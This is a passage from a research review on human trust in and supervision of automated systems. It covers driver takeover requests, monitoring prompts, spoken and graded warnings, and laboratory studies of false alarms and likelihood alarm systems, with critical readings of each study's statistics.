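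Lee and Pitts varied the accuracy of the confidence display in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, a simulator study with 20 drivers. When the displayed confidence matched the car's reliability, drivers made more correct decisions about taking over and trusted the car more. Intermittent errors are probably harder to handle than a constant bias, which a driver could learn to correct for.

### Asking for attention before asking for control

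A car can also prompt the driver to watch the road for a few seconds, which falls between a confidence report and a takeover request. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) based this prompt on a map instead of the car's sensors. The simulated car could not predict from a distance whether anyone would step onto a zebra crossing, but a map could identify the crossing as a place where a takeover was likely.

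Drivers played tablet games while the car drove itself. Each participant completed one drive with both monitoring requests and takeover requests, and one with takeover requests alone. Both drives had five crossings, two of them with pedestrians. In the drive with monitoring requests, a voice said "Please monitor" and an eye-shaped icon appeared twelve seconds before each crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, leaving five seconds before a collision. If the crossing was empty, the car carried on and withdrew the monitoring request. Of 41 recruits, 38 provided usable driving data.

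When the takeover request came, drivers who had first received a monitoring request already had their eyes on the road in 61 of 68 cases, compared with 15 of 67 without one. Many had also put their hands on the wheel, although nobody had asked them to. Drivers who got the monitoring request braked 0.44 seconds sooner. Lu and colleagues calculate that hard braking for that long cuts speed by another 13 km/h.

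The requests caused almost no needless takeovers, with drivers braking at only one of 114 empty crossings. Between crossings they watched the road no more than before, which suggests that the requests did not interfere with their free time. They reported a lower workload with monitoring requests than without, and 31 of the 38 preferred the system with requests. The heartbeat display increased drivers' effort, probably because they had to keep checking it, whereas a monitoring request alerts them.

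The cost-loss rule helps explain why this design is attractive. Looking up from a game takes far less effort than taking the wheel, so a car can reasonably issue a monitoring request at a much lower chance of failure than would justify a takeover request. That holds as long as drivers keep responding. In this experiment, two in five monitoring requests led to a takeover request, and Lu and colleagues warn that drivers might start ignoring monitoring requests over longer use on real roads.

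*Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) studied a similar alert in an online simulation with 60 people and varied traffic and distractions. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze who designed the heartbeat display.) When an alert came before the takeover request, participants gave higher ratings to the amount of notice, their own preparedness and the alert's effectiveness, and they better understood the reason for the takeover. The alert made it only modestly easier to switch away from a distracting task. Most of these results concern how ready people felt, so they are better evidence about what drivers understand than about how well they would take over on a road.

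### When no warning comes

Lu and colleagues ended their experiment with a third drive in which they withheld the last takeover request. The car asked drivers to monitor the road but gave no further alert when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, even though all three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

| | Takeover request only | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Monitoring request only |
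|---|---|---|---|
| Braking began after pedestrians appeared | 2.30 s | 1.86 s | 2.37 s |
| Closest time to collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s | 1.98 s |
| Collisions | 1 (deliberate) | 0 | 3 |

The averages in the last column leave out the three drivers who crashed. The others braked about as late as they had with no monitoring request, even though they were now watching the road. The car may partly explain their smaller margin, since a takeover request switched off the automation and made the car slow slightly.

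In interviews, the three drivers who crashed said they had expected a takeover request and relied on it. They had reason to, since every pedestrian in the first two drives had come with a request. They waited for one even though the instructions had said the car would issue it only if it detected the danger. The crash rate is imprecise because there were so few drivers (95% interval about 2% to 21%). Even so, the result shows that an early warning can get drivers to watch the road without making them ready to act, because they may still leave that decision to the car.

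The researchers had scripted a silent failure, in which a car misses a hazard or plans a path into it and gives no warning. A confidence report does not protect drivers when the car is confident but wrong, as in run 5 of the ten-run example. One alternative is to show drivers what the car has detected or plans to do, so they can spot the mistake themselves.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Awareness to Intent*. Their 48 drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car. An image projected over the road showed one group boxes around the objects the car had detected, another group the car's planned path as a green line, and a third group both. A fourth group saw neither. The researchers left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading the drivers. Each driver faced six silent failures, three with hazards in plain view and three with hazards that were hidden at first.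 The clue to a failure was, for example, a pedestrian with no box or a green line that ran straight through a pedestrian.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the analysed failures, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on that rate. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which drivers with any of the three displays reported better awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over in time. But drivers rated their awareness in a questionnaire after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Avoiding a crash may well have made them feel that they had been alert, so the takeover could have influenced the rating rather than the reverse. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

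The effects on trust are a reason for caution. Drivers rated their trust in a car that had just failed to respond to a hazard, yet the green line raised trust by about 16 points compared with no display, and the line with boxes raised it by about 21. The average rating across all drivers was 46. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, but they produced the best awareness, better than boxes and line together. Showing the car's plans may therefore reassure drivers more than it informs them. It did not measurably reduce takeovers, but with 12 drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in either direction.

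Driving conditions mattered more than the displays. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night, and about 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first. These differences are large, because the average driver took control only 1.1 seconds before the event ended.

### From the simulator to the road

Failures are far more frequent in these simulators than on roads. The heartbeat drives had one failure in 20 minutes, a rate that Kunze and colleagues consider unrealistically high. Lu and colleagues' drivers met two hazards in 14 minutes, and Wang and colleagues' met six failures in a single drive.

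This matters because a larger share of warnings are false when failures are rarer. Suppose a display reaches its highest level before every failure and also once an hour when no failure follows. If the car fails three times an hour, as in the heartbeat drives, three of every four of these warnings are correct. If it fails once in 100 hours, only one in 101 is. Tijerina and colleagues' results suggest that drivers would respond less readily long before failures became that rare.

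Frequent failures also keep drivers in practice. Before the first heartbeat experiment, participants spent 30 to 40 minutes in training scenarios with several emergency manoeuvres, whereas someone who owns an automated car might not have taken over in an emergency for months. Most participants drove for one session, so they had little time to become complacent or tired of warnings. Longer use could also help, because drivers might learn what each level of a display means and need fewer glances to read it. A single session cannot show whether longer use would help or harm drivers overall.

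The samples are small and mostly young. Average ages ranged from 27 to 31 in the experiments by Kunze, Lu, Wang and their colleagues. Gerber and colleagues recruited a broader group, aged 20 to 76, but did not test takeovers.

People behave differently in a simulator because nobody can be hurt. One of Lu and colleagues' participants hit a pedestrian on purpose to see whether the car would brake by itself. The researchers suggest that virtual hazards may also have encouraged others to wait and see when the car failed to issue a takeover request. But they cite an on-road study by Victor and colleagues (2018), which found that drivers can fail to act even when they have been alerted and are watching the road. The simulator is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the three accidental crashes.

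These experiments also differ from real cars in where the uncertainty came from. Kunze and colleagues based it on the density of the fog, Lu and colleagues used the location of zebra crossings, and Gerber and colleagues asked 18 experts to rate a film of the drive from moment to moment. None of the three used a driving system's own estimate of its chance of failure. A real estimate would miss some failures and signal uncertainty when nothing was wrong. Experiments by Tijerina and colleagues and by Lee and Pitts did include unreliable reports, but they had only 54 drivers in total.

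## Experiments with spoken warnings and takeover requests

A spoken warning can include a reason, unlike a vibrating seat, but the reason takes time to say. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues recorded a long and a short version of the same warning for *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024). "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude" took 3.2 seconds to say, and "Strong wind! High altitude!" took 2.1 seconds.

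Suppose a car gives a warning of that length seven seconds before it would hit an obstacle. Seven seconds is common in simulators. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, used it and required drivers to drop their other task at once. Suppose also that the driver needs 2.3 seconds to regain control. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports this as the average after an urgent alert on a test track.

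With a seven-second warning, a driver who waits for the full sentence before reacting has 1.5 seconds left to avoid the obstacle (7 − 3.2 − 2.3). A driver who waits for the fragments has 2.6 seconds, and one who reacts to an opening tone and listens to the reason while taking the wheel has 4.7 seconds. At 70 mph, the car travels 100 metres during the full sentence. Gundappa and colleagues also put a beep and about 1.5 seconds of silence before each message, and that silence would use up the time left to a driver who waits for the full sentence.

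The car should therefore request the takeover first and explain afterwards, provided that drivers can listen and act at the same time. They may not do this well, since Gundappa and colleagues cite an experiment by Walch and colleagues (2015) in which drivers took hold of the wheel significantly later when an explanation came with the request. Under the threshold rule, a spoken reason is justified only if it improves the driver's choice of manoeuvre by more than the delay reduces *s*, the share of the loss that a takeover prevents.

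### A drone that says what is wrong

Gundappa and colleagues tested whether spoken reasons improve that choice. They recruited 400 native English speakers online and did not require experience with drones. Each person watched ten videos in which a simulated drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then ran into trouble. A beep started a ten-second takeover request. After the request ended, the person had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as going down, going left or landing immediately.

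The right action often depended on information missing from the camera view. For example, when a drone was struggling with strong wind at high altitude, a person who saw only a mountain ahead might send it up, where the wind was stronger, instead of down. Icons around the picture showed the wind speed, altitude, battery level and other readings.

The request had five versions, with 80 people assigned to each. One group heard only beeps. A second heard a beep and saw the relevant icons light up in yellow. A third saw the lit icons and heard a synthetic male voice describe the problem in full sentences, while a fourth saw the icons and heard the voice speak in fragments. In the fifth version, the voice used full sentences and each icon lit up only when the voice mentioned it.

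The researchers predicted that speech with icons would work better than beeps or icons alone, that fragments would work better than sentences, and that synchronised icons would work better than icons lit from the start. They tested each prediction on the share of correct choices, the time people took to choose, and people's ratings of whether they had recognised the problem and how obvious the solution was.

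| Comparison | Correct choices | Time to choose | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and icons, against beeps or icons alone | 68%, against 49% and 57% (both differences significant) | About 3 s in every group | Better recognition than with beeps; no other significant difference |
| Fragments against sentences | Fewer with fragments (*p* = 0.07) | No difference | No difference |
| Synchronised icons against icons lit from the start | Fewer when synchronised (*p* = 0.14) | Slower when synchronised (*p* = 0.06) | No difference |

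Speech with icons led to more correct choices but did not make people faster. Neither idea for refining the message worked, and if anything, the results leaned the other way. The researchers suspect that fragments are harder to process and that people want information as soon as it is available, in an order they choose.

The 68% in the table comes from 13 of the 20 videos, which the researchers selected after looking at the results. Across all 20, the share of correct choices was 57% with speech and icons, 51% with icons and 49% with beeps, and the researchers report no significance test for these figures. For the seven excluded videos, the share works out to about 38% with speech and icons, compared with 49% with beeps. In five of those videos, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead. Many people responded to the damage by choosing to land, although another icon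 showed that landing was impossible.

The researchers excluded these videos because they were testing whether the request drew attention to the problem, and in a sense it had. This distinction matters little to a supervisor, because a well-informed but wrong decision can still cause a crash. A spoken reason can draw attention to one fact and away from another that is also needed for the decision. Several participants said they would have liked the message to hint at a solution.

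The failure of fragments does not settle how long an emergency warning should be. Every request lasted ten seconds regardless of the message's length, and nobody could act before it ended. Fragments save about a second of speech, but here that only lengthened the silence afterwards, so it could not make anyone faster. When a driver gets only seven seconds of warning, that second is much of the time they have to spare.

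In the three groups without fragments or synchronised icons, participants ran out of time on only 3% of the videos, and the researchers suggest that five seconds might be enough time to choose. But participants had nothing else to do, so they were already watching when the beep came. A person absorbed in another task would have more to catch up on.

### An agent that gives its reasons now or later

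A car could shorten its message by giving the reason only when the driver asks for it. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) compared this approach with always giving the reason. The study put 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car, where small humanoid robots spoke the messages. On the first drive, a robot told the driver what was happening or what to do and immediately explained why. On the second, a different robot left out the reason, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice per event to hear the rest.

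The robots gave half the drivers only true information and gave the other half information of which one piece in three was false. The takeovers were necessary in both groups, because the car had met fog, roadworks or some other situation it could not handle.

Drivers took 2.45 seconds to switch off the automation after the words "please take over" when the robots had given false information, compared with 1.54 seconds when the robots were always right. The difference did not depend on how much the robot said at once. Taylor and colleagues think that drivers who had noticed the robot make an error checked the road for themselves before acting. Checking is sensible when the source is unreliable, but it delays the response to a genuine request by almost a second.

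The evidence that false information reduced compliance is weak for a result reported as significant, because drivers refused only nine of some 240 requests in the whole experiment. With the robot that waited for questions, drivers who heard false information complied with significantly fewer requests (*p* = 0.035). There was no such difference with the robot that gave its reasons at once, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that full explanations kept drivers from noticing how unreliable the robot was. But the published statistics for the waiting robot fit a pattern in which four of the 15 drivers who heard false information refused at least one request and none of the other 15 did. An exact test on those counts gives *p* = 0.10.

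It is also debatable whether complying showed too much trust, because a driver who hears a wrong explanation of a real hazard is still right to take the wheel. Refusing had no bad consequences here, since the car avoided the obstacle by itself to spare participants a simulated crash. Among drivers who heard false information, top speed after a takeover was about 5 km/h higher with the robot that explained itself at once, which fits the worry about overconfidence. Average speed and steering did not differ reliably.

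Eighteen of the 30 drivers preferred the robot that gave its reasons at once, and some of them said that having to ask could be dangerous under time pressure. The others preferred the robot that waited to be asked, and found its shorter messages less distracting. Nine drivers never asked that robot anything. Drivers rated it as quicker and said they knew better how to deal with it, but they also said it took more effort.

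All participants met the explaining robot first, so that they would know what they could ask for later. Practice could therefore explain any difference in results between the two robots, but not the slower takeovers after false information, because that comparison was between separate groups.

### Polite, forceful and matching voices

The wording of a takeover request affects how quickly people take over, as well as what they do. In the Level 3 experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 25 people rode in a prototype on a test track and could use a tablet freely. When they received the urgent alert, a red light with the instruction to "turn off autodrive now", they regained control in 2.3 seconds, the figure used above. When the car instead began with a tone, a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown, they took 17.0 seconds on average.

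Some participants waited until the second of the four stages, when a spoken alert asked them to turn off the automation, but all had regained control before the third. The first message told them to prepare and showed how long they had, so those who waited were probably using that time rather than ignoring the message. They had also seen a video of the whole sequence and knew that stronger warnings would follow.

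A car can give this kind of notice only when the need for a takeover is known well in advance. If the car has detected only a possible problem, a countdown makes the timing look more certain than it is. For example, a driver who sees twelve seconds left on the display might finish an email and be unprepared if the lane markings disappear after five.

*Assertive takeover requests* (2023) compared assertive and non-assertive signals in a driving simulator. Drivers reacted faster and braked harder after the assertive ones, though whether harder braking is an improvement depends on the traffic behind. Stress and later driving did not differ between the two, which is evidence against the concern that assertive requests unsettle drivers.

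The best tone may also depend on the driver's personality. In *Similarity may be safer*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 49 drivers spoken takeover requests in a dominant or a submissive style. Drivers turned their attention to the road sooner and took over more steadily when the style matched their own personality. Takeovers were faster but less steady after a traffic accident than at roadworks, and a matching voice reduced that loss of steadiness. To use this finding, a carmaker would need to know each driver's personality, and a shared car would need to identify the driver.

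These experiments varied how forceful the spoken takeover requests were. A more forceful voice may also sound more certain that danger is near, but none of the experiments separated the effect of forcefulness from the effect of apparent certainty.

### Sounding unsure

Confident people tend to speak faster and louder, with fewer and shorter pauses, according to research reviewed in *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a paper on conveying uncertain data through speech, text and charts. Their pitch is also more likely to fall at the end of an utterance, while a doubtful speaker's tends to rise. Listeners judge a speaker's certainty by much the same cues, and hear a lower-pitched voice as more confident.

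These cues also convey uncertainty in artificial voices. The review draws here on *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, 2022), which varied speech rate, pitch and the position of an "uh" in synthetic speech. *On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis* (Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues, 2019) found that a voice with more cues sounded less certain, and that intonation and hesitation had a clearer effect than pauses. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey of research on "uh" and "um", describes a question-answering system that sounded less certain to listeners when delays and fillers preceded its answers.

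In principle, then, a car could sound unsure without adding a sentence about its confidence. But hesitating also takes time, and it conflicts with sounding urgent, because fast speech makes a warning sound both more urgent and more confident. A car that is unsure of the road and has four seconds left needs to convey both doubt and urgency, but speaking more slowly to convey doubt makes the warning sound less urgent.

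The opposite problem is probably more common, since an ordinary synthetic voice will read "I may not manage this bend" as smoothly as any other sentence. Even human speakers are hard to read. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) asked speakers how certain they were and a panel of listeners how certain the speakers sounded, and the two ratings often disagreed. A synthetic voice's tone is informative only if designers link it to the agent's actual chance of success.

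Speech may also make an agent seem more credible than it is. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 2,165 people in which adding a voice to a language model's written answers raised ratings of their accuracy. People might likewise give more weight to "I'm fairly sure" when they hear it than when they read it. However, participants in the experiment rated answers and didn't have to decide whether to take control.

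Hardly any experiments measure how spoken uncertainty affects takeovers. Most research on uncertain-sounding voices measures only the listener's impression, and *From Delays to Densities* points out that it usually concerns how confident the speaker seems, not how certain the information is. In the takeover experiments by Gundappa, Taylor, Blanco, Ma and their colleagues, the agent never said how likely it was to fail. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but the voice in their study stated only the car's general accuracy. A direct test would keep the hazard and message length fixed, change "I might lose the lane" to "I'll probably lose the lane", and measure who takes the wheel and when.

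### When the driver answers back

A car with a language model can also use conversation as a new source of evidence about its driver. Feng imagines such a car approaching unfamiliar roadworks and asking its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." This could mean that the driver has understood the scene and can steer through it, but it could equally express confidence in the car or a wish to cooperate and get back to the film.

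The glance is ambiguous for the same reason. Software that predicts readiness from eye movements may have been trained on drivers who looked up because they had noticed something, but a driver who looks up on request makes the same movement, perhaps without taking anything in. Even behaviour that looks like readiness can be misleading, as it was before the three accidental crashes in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

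The car could ask a harder question, such as which lane is open. A correct answer would be better evidence of understanding than "I'm ready", but a two-second question and a two-second answer would use four of the seven seconds. Feng argues that a question is worthwhile only if it contributes enough to the driving decision to justify the time it takes. The car must also have a safe manoeuvre available throughout the exchange, in case the driver says nothing or replies "hang on".

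Researchers in the fixed-message experiments controlled exactly what each person heard, but a language model may phrase the same warning differently each time. Feng warns that a paraphrase can change the certainty or permission a warning implies. "You may need to take over" and "Be ready to take over" could come from the same estimate, yet the second sounds more definite. "You can continue reading" implies that the driver does not need to watch the road. Carmakers could reduce this risk by fixing one tested phrase for each level of confidence and letting the model write only the reason that follows.

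## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and graded alarms

A laboratory alarm gives the same signal every time, so researchers can study how people respond to its errors without differences in wording affecting the results. In the standard experiment, a person does one task by hand while an imperfect alarm monitors another. The researchers set how often the alarm sounds falsely and how often it misses a real problem. They measure compliance by how readily the person responds when the alarm sounds. They often measure reliance by how well the person does the manual task while the alarm is silent, since repeatedly checking the monitored task makes people do the manual one less well.

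### False alarms and misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while also watching for a gauge to leave its safe range. The safe range changed every 30 seconds and took some mental arithmetic to work out. The gauge left it in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm. The others heard a synthetic voice say "one" whenever the alarm detected a problem, and they knew in advance what kind of errors to expect, if any.

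| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems the alarm caught | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Normal trials with a false alarm | – | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Response time to a problem the alarm caught | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Accuracy in spotting problems (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

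Misses lowered reliance but not compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm. When it was silent, they tracked the ball less well, with an average error of 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. They were right to look away from the ball, because 44% of the silent trials contained a problem.

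False alarms lowered compliance, as expected. Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect alarm. They accepted 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they must usually have read the gauge before answering. More surprisingly, their tracking error before the alarm sounded was 243. Their alarm never missed a problem, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent. By Meyer's account of compliance and reliance, false alarms should not have affected their tracking during that time.

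Dixon and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The frequent alarms may have disrupted tracking, or false alarms may have damaged trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses. Students may also have read the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. They doubt this last explanation because the students' decisions were slow, but the design makes it hard to dismiss. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start, so a student who read the gauge early was preparing for an alarm that almost always came. Students would have less reason to prepare if alarms were rarer. Each group also had only seven or eight students, and the difference in tracking error between the two imperfect alarms could be due to chance.

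Student pilots showed the opposite pattern in two experiments reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). The pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alarm warned of other aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alarm produced as many misses as false alarms. In the second, with 12 new pilots, it produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group tracked better (an average error of 245, compared with 274 in the first group) and were much more accurate at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic. The researchers could not fully explain the gain in accuracy, which is larger than one would expect from the slight difference between the two alarms.

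The two studies differed in how often an alarm was correct, about 70% of the time in the pilots' second experiment and 56% for Dixon and colleagues' students. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore be acceptable if it means fewer misses. An alarm also doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested alarms with reliabilities from 69% to 94% in a flight simulation, and every group did better on the monitored task than a group without an alarm. But the false-alarm version in Dixon and colleagues' experiment was right in only 60% of trials, and its users did worse than students with no alarm.

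### When people can check the evidence

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested when people ignore an alarm, obey it or check it first. In four experiments, 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies by doing sums while an alarm system inspected about six containers of finished product per minute. The system showed a red light for a suspected fault and a green light otherwise. Participants could then send the container for rework or let it pass.

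The system flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones throughout. The researchers varied only the share of bad containers, from 5% to 81%, which changed the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90%. Before the main task, participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for each mistake, and then saw the system's true error rates. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

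In the first experiment, participants could not check the containers. When 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, 16 of 21 people responded to nearly all of them. When half or fewer were correct, 16 of 35 people ignored at least nine in ten alarms, an extreme cry-wolf effect. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring every alarm earned the most points when fewer than half of the alarms were correct. Responding to some of them is worse, because a person who can't check the alarms can't tell which are true. If 30% of alarms are correct, ignoring them all gives the right decision 70% of the time. Responding to a random 30% of them lowers that to 58%.

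The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, when 80 new participants could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, people checked nearly all of them and made the right decision after 98% of alarms. When 70% of alarms were correct, people made the right decision after only 82%, because they obeyed more alarms without checking.

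This vigilance reduced the average number of orders from 75 to 61 among participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less. At the first experiment's pace of about 75 orders in 13 minutes, at 1.5 points each, a participant could have earned just over one point in the eight seconds a check took. When only one alarm in ten was correct, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average, before subtracting the points lost to the delay. By this rough calculation, checks gained more points than they lost only when between about 30% and 70% of alarms were correct.

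People also treated the two kinds of error differently, although both carried the same penalty. They often accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but rarely a 10% risk of letting a bad one through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered misses more serious in a chemical plant, or found it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

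In the third experiment, each check took longer, about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less. In the fourth, checks were short again but participants had a third task. They ignored most alarms when 10% were correct and obeyed most when 70% were. This suggests that easy access to test results may not prevent alarm fatigue in a developer who is supervising several agents and has too much other work.

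None of the four experiments showed false alarms reducing reliance. When nine in ten alarms were false, people still almost never checked a green light. However, 98% of that group's green lights were correct, the highest share of any group, so any loss of reliance may have been too small to notice. The researchers also counted only clicks, whereas Dixon and colleagues' tracking task could detect the effect of a glance.

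### How attention produces complacency

The fourth experiment also helps explain why people stop checking when an alarm is silent. When people had one other task to do, those whose green lights were wrong 7% of the time checked about 40% of the green lights. When they had two other tasks, they checked about 9%. The alarm was equally reliable in both cases, so the drop came from the extra demand on their attention.

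Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and likewise explained complacency as the result of manual tasks competing with an automated one for attention. On this view, a complacent supervisor may be working hard on something else. The manual tasks need constant input, while a system that nearly always works gives few reminders to check it. A more reliable system can therefore leave people less prepared for its rare failures.

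People may have been checking green lights too often before the rate fell from 40% to 9%, so the drop doesn't prove that they became complacent. A green light that was wrong 7% of the time was not worth an eight-second check under the experiment's scoring. If each missed fault had taken away 50 points instead of two, every green light would have been worth checking.

Missed faults can then become more dangerous than false alarms. Consider 100 containers from the group in which 5% were bad. The system flags 38 good containers and four of the five bad ones. A person who checks every alarm finds all four and spends five minutes on needless checks. The fifth bad container gets a green light and goes through unchecked. People notice and complain about the false alarms, but a designer who responds by making the alarm less sensitive will let more faults through in the same way.

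### Alarms with more than two levels

The alarms so far were binary (on or off). A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how likely a real problem is, so it is the closest laboratory counterpart to a graded confidence report. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the two kinds with 60 participants in the same simulated plant. Both alarms flagged 68 of every 100 containers. The binary alarm gave the same signal for all 68 and was correct 43% of the time. The likelihood alarm divided them into 16 "alarms", of which 88% were correct, and 52 "warnings", of which 29% were correct.

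When participants could not check, they responded to about 70% of the binary alarms. With the likelihood alarm, they responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings. The cry-wolf effect remained, but it now affected the warnings, which people could most safely ignore. When participants could check, they checked 92% of the binary alarms. With the likelihood alarm, they checked the warnings just as often but obeyed 63% of the alarms without checking. They also completed more orders with the likelihood alarm, whether or not they could check.

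In a later study by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, likelihood alarms lost this advantage when checks became more costly.

Adding a fourth alarm level gives people more information, but they may not use it. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested two, three and four levels with 44 participants who could not check the signals. The table shows how many signals people responded to at each level, with the share of correct signals in brackets. The last two rows are estimates from those responses, based on the assumption that people chose at random among signals of the same level and repaired nothing after a green light.

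| | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 38 of 68 (43%) | 16 of 16 (88%) | 16 of 16 (88%) |
| Upper warning | – | 12 of 52 (29%) | 12 of 18 (50%) |
| Lower warning | – | – | 1 of 34 (18%) |
| Estimated needless repairs | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Estimated misses, of 30 bad containers | 14 | 13 | 10 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with each added level, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of misses did not differ significantly. The estimates suggest that four levels might also prevent a few misses, but 44 people may be too few to show it.

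Participants with four levels treated the lower warning almost exactly like a green light. The researchers suspected that people had reduced the four levels to two, in effect a binary alarm with a higher threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this idea by adding such an alarm to the comparison. It sounded only for containers that would have received an alarm or an upper warning from the four-level system, and was right 69% of the time.

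The binary alarm with the higher threshold gave the best results. On its own, it missed the most bad containers, but its users obeyed it consistently and missed fewer of them than any other group did. People with the more sensitive binary alarm lost more by ignoring true alarms than they gained from its sensitivity. Roulston and Smith's model of forecasts predicts this kind of reversal when false alarms reduce compliance. Most people with the four-level alarm again ignored the lower warnings, and half obeyed the upper ones as if they were alarms.

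Reducing four levels to two was reasonable here, because participants had only two possible actions, to repair the container or leave it alone. In the earlier experiment with checks, participants had three possible actions, and they obeyed most alarms, checked most warnings and did not act on green lights. These results suggest that an extra level helps if it calls for a different action, and that people will otherwise merge it with a neighbouring level.

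A higher threshold helped mainly because people stopped ignoring alarms. But they rarely ignored even poor alarms when they could check the evidence and were not too busy, so a more sensitive alarm might catch more faults in that situation. The experiment did not test this. It also penalized misses and needless repairs equally, whereas a missed fault in a real plant could cost far more than a needless repair.

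Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit in either experiment from giving pilots a three-level alarm instead of a two-level one, and tracking was slightly worse with three levels in the first experiment. The spoken version of the alarm was "conflict conflict" for a clear threat and "traffic traffic" for a doubtful one. The researchers had chosen the doubtful cases because they were hard to judge, and about half turned out to be real conflicts. The middle level therefore alerted pilots to a difficult decision but did little to help them make it.

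Adding alarm levels did harm in one condition of Zhou's (2026) baggage-screening study, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*. Eighteen graduate students looked for weapons and other forbidden items in X-ray images with advice from an automated system. The binary version said "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain judgements. Each student used both versions at one of three reliability levels, with six students at each level.

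When the system was right 90% of the time, students did worse with the graded version than with the binary one. Their average *d*′ was 1.87, below the 2.56 the system achieved alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two versions did not differ significantly. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable systems and binary alarms suit more reliable ones, but a significant result supports only the advice about more reliable systems.

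The extra messages contained useful information even at 90% reliability. Forbidden items were present in about 22% of the "Possible safe" images and only 2% of the "Safe" ones. Students could have ignored the difference and treated the graded system as binary, so the lower score must reflect how they used the messages. Perhaps the hedged messages led students to override correct advice. But with six people in a group, one or two confused participants could have a large effect on the average. Three of the 21 students Zhou recruited are also missing from the analysis, and Zhou explains only one of these exclusions.

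### Which reliability figures to show

Participants in the plant experiments saw how often each signal was right, but a designer could describe the same alarm in other ways. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three descriptions in an experiment at the University of Michigan. Sixty participants kept a drifting circle centred on one screen and looked for people in photographs from simulated drones on another. They could see only one screen at a time. A detector said "Danger" if it found a person and was silent otherwise.

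The first group saw the detector's overall success rate. The second saw the predictive values of its alarms and its silences. The third saw the hit rate, which is the share of real threats that set off the alarm, and the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of safe cases that did not. Everyone used both a less reliable and a more reliable detector. The table gives the result for the less reliable detector first.

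| Figures shown | Values | Silences left unchecked | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.6; 12.2 |
| Predictive values (alarm, silence) | 54%, 92%; 78%, 97% | 84%; 91% | 11.0; 12.2 |
| Hit rate, correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69%; 93%, 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.9; 11.4 |

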